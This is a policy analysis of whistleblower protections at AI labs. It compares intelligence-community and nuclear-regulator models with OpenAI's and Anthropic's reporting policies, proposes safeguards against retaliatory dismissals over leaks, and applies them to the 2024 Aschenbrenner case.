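A year after the order, President Obama issued a directive, PPD-19, that forbids agencies to retaliate against intelligence staff who report wrongdoing through approved channels, including by revoking their security clearances. If an employee's agency rejects her complaint of retaliation, she can ask for a review by three inspectors general, officials who investigate misconduct within government agencies. They can recommend that the agency reinstate her, but the head of the agency makes the final decision.

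POGO's *President Obama Issues Landmark Directive for National Security and Intelligence Community Whistleblowers* says the group had repeatedly urged the government to include real protections for lawful whistleblowers in its efforts against leaks. emptywheel's *Obama Provides Paper Protection for Whistleblowers … Why Now?* (2012) reports that POGO and its allies welcomed the directive as a first step, but cautioned that it offered no legal review and didn't protect disclosures to Congress. Congress has since written some of the directive's protections into law.

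Internal review of retaliation complaints appears to have worked poorly at six government agencies. In 2018 The Daily Beast reported on an unpublished official review of 190 complaints there. Only one employee had won, after 742 days. Some of the other 189 complaints were surely weak, but it is hard to believe that all of them were. The agencies' own inspectors general handle complaints first, so the figure is mainly evidence against internal review.

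In 2016, an outside panel found that the National Security Agency's inspector general, whose office was supposed to protect whistleblowers, had retaliated against one. He disputed the finding and appealed. An official who is independent of an agency's managers may need outside review as much as the managers do.

### Nuclear power plants

At nuclear plants, as at AI labs, some of what workers know would help a saboteur, but workers are also likely to be the first to notice a danger. A US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regulation, 10 CFR 50.7, forbids plant operators from punishing workers who report safety problems to their employer or to the NRC. It also forbids agreements that would stop workers from going to the NRC. The NRC can fine an operator or suspend its licence, but a worker who wants her job back has to go to the Labor Department.

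In 1996 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issued a nonbinding policy statement asking operators to maintain a "safety conscious work environment", where staff feel free to raise concerns and managers deal with them promptly. Guidance from 2005 suggests that senior managers check proposed disciplinary measures for signs of retaliation before carrying them out. The NRC also stations inspectors at nuclear plants, so workers can raise concerns with a government official on site.

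The NRC went much further at the Millstone plant in Connecticut, where managers had retaliated against workers who raised safety concerns. In October 1996 the agency ordered the operator to bring in an independent group to oversee its handling of employees' concerns. All three reactors had already shut down, and the operator needed the NRC's approval to restart them. The agency lifted the order in 1999.

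This is probably the most effective of the three government models, because the regulator can keep a reactor closed, and a closed reactor loses money every day. But it doesn't prevent every problem. In 2016, twenty years after the policy statement, the NRC told the Tennessee Valley Authority that some staff at its Watts Bar plant didn't feel free to raise concerns. The NRC did at least find out, which would be harder at an AI lab with no government inspectors on site.

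### OpenAI's policy

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), revised in January, treats misconduct and AI safety concerns differently. For a credible report of misconduct, the company first checks for conflicts of interest and then assigns an investigation team. The investigators report their findings to "the appropriate manager" to agree on the outcome and any discipline. The policy doesn't specify who that would be if the report were about a senior executive.

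A safety concern goes to Compliance, which asks subject experts whether the right people made the decision with enough information. Compliance can refer the concern to senior leaders, an internal Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee, but the policy states that this is not a formal investigation. An employee who complains that a test was too short might therefore learn only that the right people had chosen to shorten it. An intentional breach of a safety policy counts as misconduct, so it should lead to a fuller inquiry.

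The policy's examples of misconduct include leaks to the media and the use of "non-approved communication channels". The security team also receives complaints, so it could hear a complaint from an employee one month and investigate her the next. If OpenAI hadn't approved Signal, it could also argue that the researchers it dismissed in autumn 2026 committed misconduct by using it, whatever their messages contained.

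OpenAI says it can't use technical data from its anonymous Integrity Line to work out who made a report. The 2024 policy also explicitly banned trying to identify the author, but that ban is missing from the main text of the new version. Restoring it would have no downside for OpenAI and would restrain investigators who come across an author's name in some other way.

In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports insiders, called the policy the most comprehensive at any frontier AI company. It judged that OpenAI had at least partly addressed eight of AIWI's thirteen recommendations. The policy still has no appeals process, no separate procedure for reports about senior leaders, and no commitment to publish how the system performs. It is also unclear how independent Compliance is from the executives. OpenAI may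 do some of these things in practice, but employees can't rely on procedures they don't know about.

### Anthropic and the other labs

Anthropic's published policy is narrower, covering only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's main set of safety commitments. Other misconduct fell under policies that were unpublished at the end of 2025. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) explains that reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, then Jared Kaplan, or to Anthropic's president if they concerned Kaplan. Both are company insiders, so a report about a decision they made together would have been awkward. Outside research partners and evaluators could apparently use the channel too.

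According to the version history of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023), a February 2026 revision added more reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a breach. Asking informally could help someone who isn't ready to accuse a colleague. Since April 2026, the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic, has been able to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers. This power covers only the risk reports, but a similar one over disputed dismissals would be valuable.

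OpenAI's board committee and Anthropic's trust could be useful reviewers because they can already see confidential material. Neither is publicly known to have reviewed a dismissal over a leak. SB 53 requires large developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel and share reports with directors, but directors who learn of a concern may not learn that the employee who raised it has since lost their job.

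Outsiders are even less able to judge the other labs. AIWI said in January 2026 that Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta had not published their whistleblowing policies. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), all four companies that answered the relevant question said they explicitly protect people who report in good faith. This is somewhat reassuring, but a survey answer can't show how a company handles a difficult case.

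Since July 2025, AIWI has campaigned for labs to publish their policies and then their results. AIWI's *AI Companies* suggests publishing figures such as the number of reports, the number of retaliation complaints and the share of whistleblowers who later left. It cites a study of 70 Dutch companies in which 54 per cent published statistics on whistleblowing cases. One person in AIWI's anonymous survey of AI insiders expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation" for using official channels. A published policy wouldn't reassure that person much, but several years of results might.

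### Safeguards and what they cost

Labs could adopt the following safeguards without waiting for a new law.

Written reasons would name the rule an employee broke, the document or message involved, and the person who made the decision. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, mention rumours that they had shared a board-level memo, and say that OpenAI never raised this with them. With written reasons, each of them would have known whether the memo was part of the case. Lawyers would probably make such reasons as vague as they could. A lab might also need to withhold some evidence from a suspected spy, but it could still show it to a reviewer.

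The reviewer should be someone whose pay and position don't depend on the executives, such as a retired judge with a fixed term. A law firm hired for a single case may hope to be hired for the next one. A board committee would be cheaper, but its members may be friends of the chief executive or the people the objection is about. The reviewer needs the power to delay a dismissal and to tell the whole board if an executive overrules the decision. Courts can step in later, but many employers send disputes to private arbitration. Sayidali and colleagues note that the pending federal proposals would bar employers from requiring arbitration in advance.

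Outside review takes time and gives one more person access to secrets. The delay needn't endanger security, because the lab can cut off the employee's access immediately and put her on paid leave. For a researcher who earns $1 million a year, two weeks of leave would cost less than $40,000.

Before an employee is dismissed over a leak, the reviewer should check whether the employee has recently raised an objection. A manager should not do this, because he might learn about a complaint he hadn't known of. Some employees will file a complaint when they sense an investigation coming, so an objection should lead to closer scrutiny of the case but not to immunity, and one made before the investigation began should count for more.

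Limits on searches would require investigators to write down which leak they are investigating, whose files they need and for which dates, and to get the reviewer's approval to go further. This would make it harder to search a critic's files until something turns up. But limits that are too strict would protect thieves. Google found Linwei Ding's earlier uploads only when it looked further back through his network history. The reviewer should approve a wider search quickly when there are signs of theft. A lab shouldn't dismiss anyone for a trivial breach found by accident.

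A lab could also publish how many people it dismissed over leaks each year and how many of them had previously raised an objection. If 4 per cent of staff had raised objections but three of the eight people dismissed had done so, that would be a reason to look closer, though not proof of retaliation. Readers might be able to identify individuals from numbers this small, so a lab might have to combine several years. Published counts are probably the weakest of these safeguards on their own, but they are easy to produce.

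Finally, staff need an approved way to talk to outside evaluators. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with safety organisations. A lab could name the evaluators, list the subjects that staff may discuss with them, provide a secure place to share files, and promise to answer other requests within a few days. It should also let employees raise concerns without their managers' approval, or the evaluators will hear only what the managers want them to. The drawbacks are that more people would hold the lab's secrets and that an evaluator who fears losing access may be reluctant to criticise the lab.

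Koch, who co-leads AIWI, and two co-authors report that in September 2026 Altman said giving independent evaluators "employee-like access" was "a great idea". OpenAI told Huo that it hasn't abandoned its safety commitment. Evaluators with such access could play a role similar to that of the NRC's resident inspectors, but California law wouldn't protect an employee who confided in them.

### The 2024 case as a test

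If Aschenbrenner's disputed account of his dismissal is true, an approved way to share documents with outside researchers might have prevented the dispute. He could have submitted his planning document, and a reviewer could have removed the line about AGI in 2027–2028 before he sent it. This would have worked only if the review was quick, since he says colleagues shared ideas with outsiders all the time without one.

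If OpenAI had no particular leak in mind, limits on searches would have mattered, because a reviewer should have refused a request to look through all of the employee's files just to see what was there. If the company already knew that the document was circulating, even a narrow search would have found it, because he had shared it openly from his work account. In either case, the reviewer should have stopped the lawyer from asking about the employee's loyalty or his views on government involvement.

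A check for objections in the previous 90 days would have missed his security memo. The reviewer would also have to ask whether any earlier warning was itself a punishment for an objection. The employee would probably have kept his job if the reviewer had cancelled the warning he received over the memo.

A suitable reviewer would have been hard to find on the board, which Altman had just rejoined, so someone from outside would have been a better choice. The current policy may not solve the original problem either, because its list of ways to raise a concern doesn't include writing directly to the board.

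If OpenAI had given Aschenbrenner written reasons for his dismissal, there would have been a dated record to compare with its later statement that his security concerns didn't lead to his departure. Izmailov would have had one too, even if he never published it. A count of the two dismissals would have revealed very little.

Aschenbrenner says OpenAI dismissed him just before his first shares vested. If the company had instead put him on paid leave for a two-week review, the shares might have vested during it, which would have given the company a reason to rush the review. A lab can avoid this by pausing vesting during the review and restoring it if the employee is cleared.

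His account may also be wrong. If the warning was for insulting colleagues, or if he had shared something more sensitive than he admits, the reviewer could have upheld the dismissal within a few weeks. OpenAI would have lost little and would now have an outsider's judgment supporting its account.
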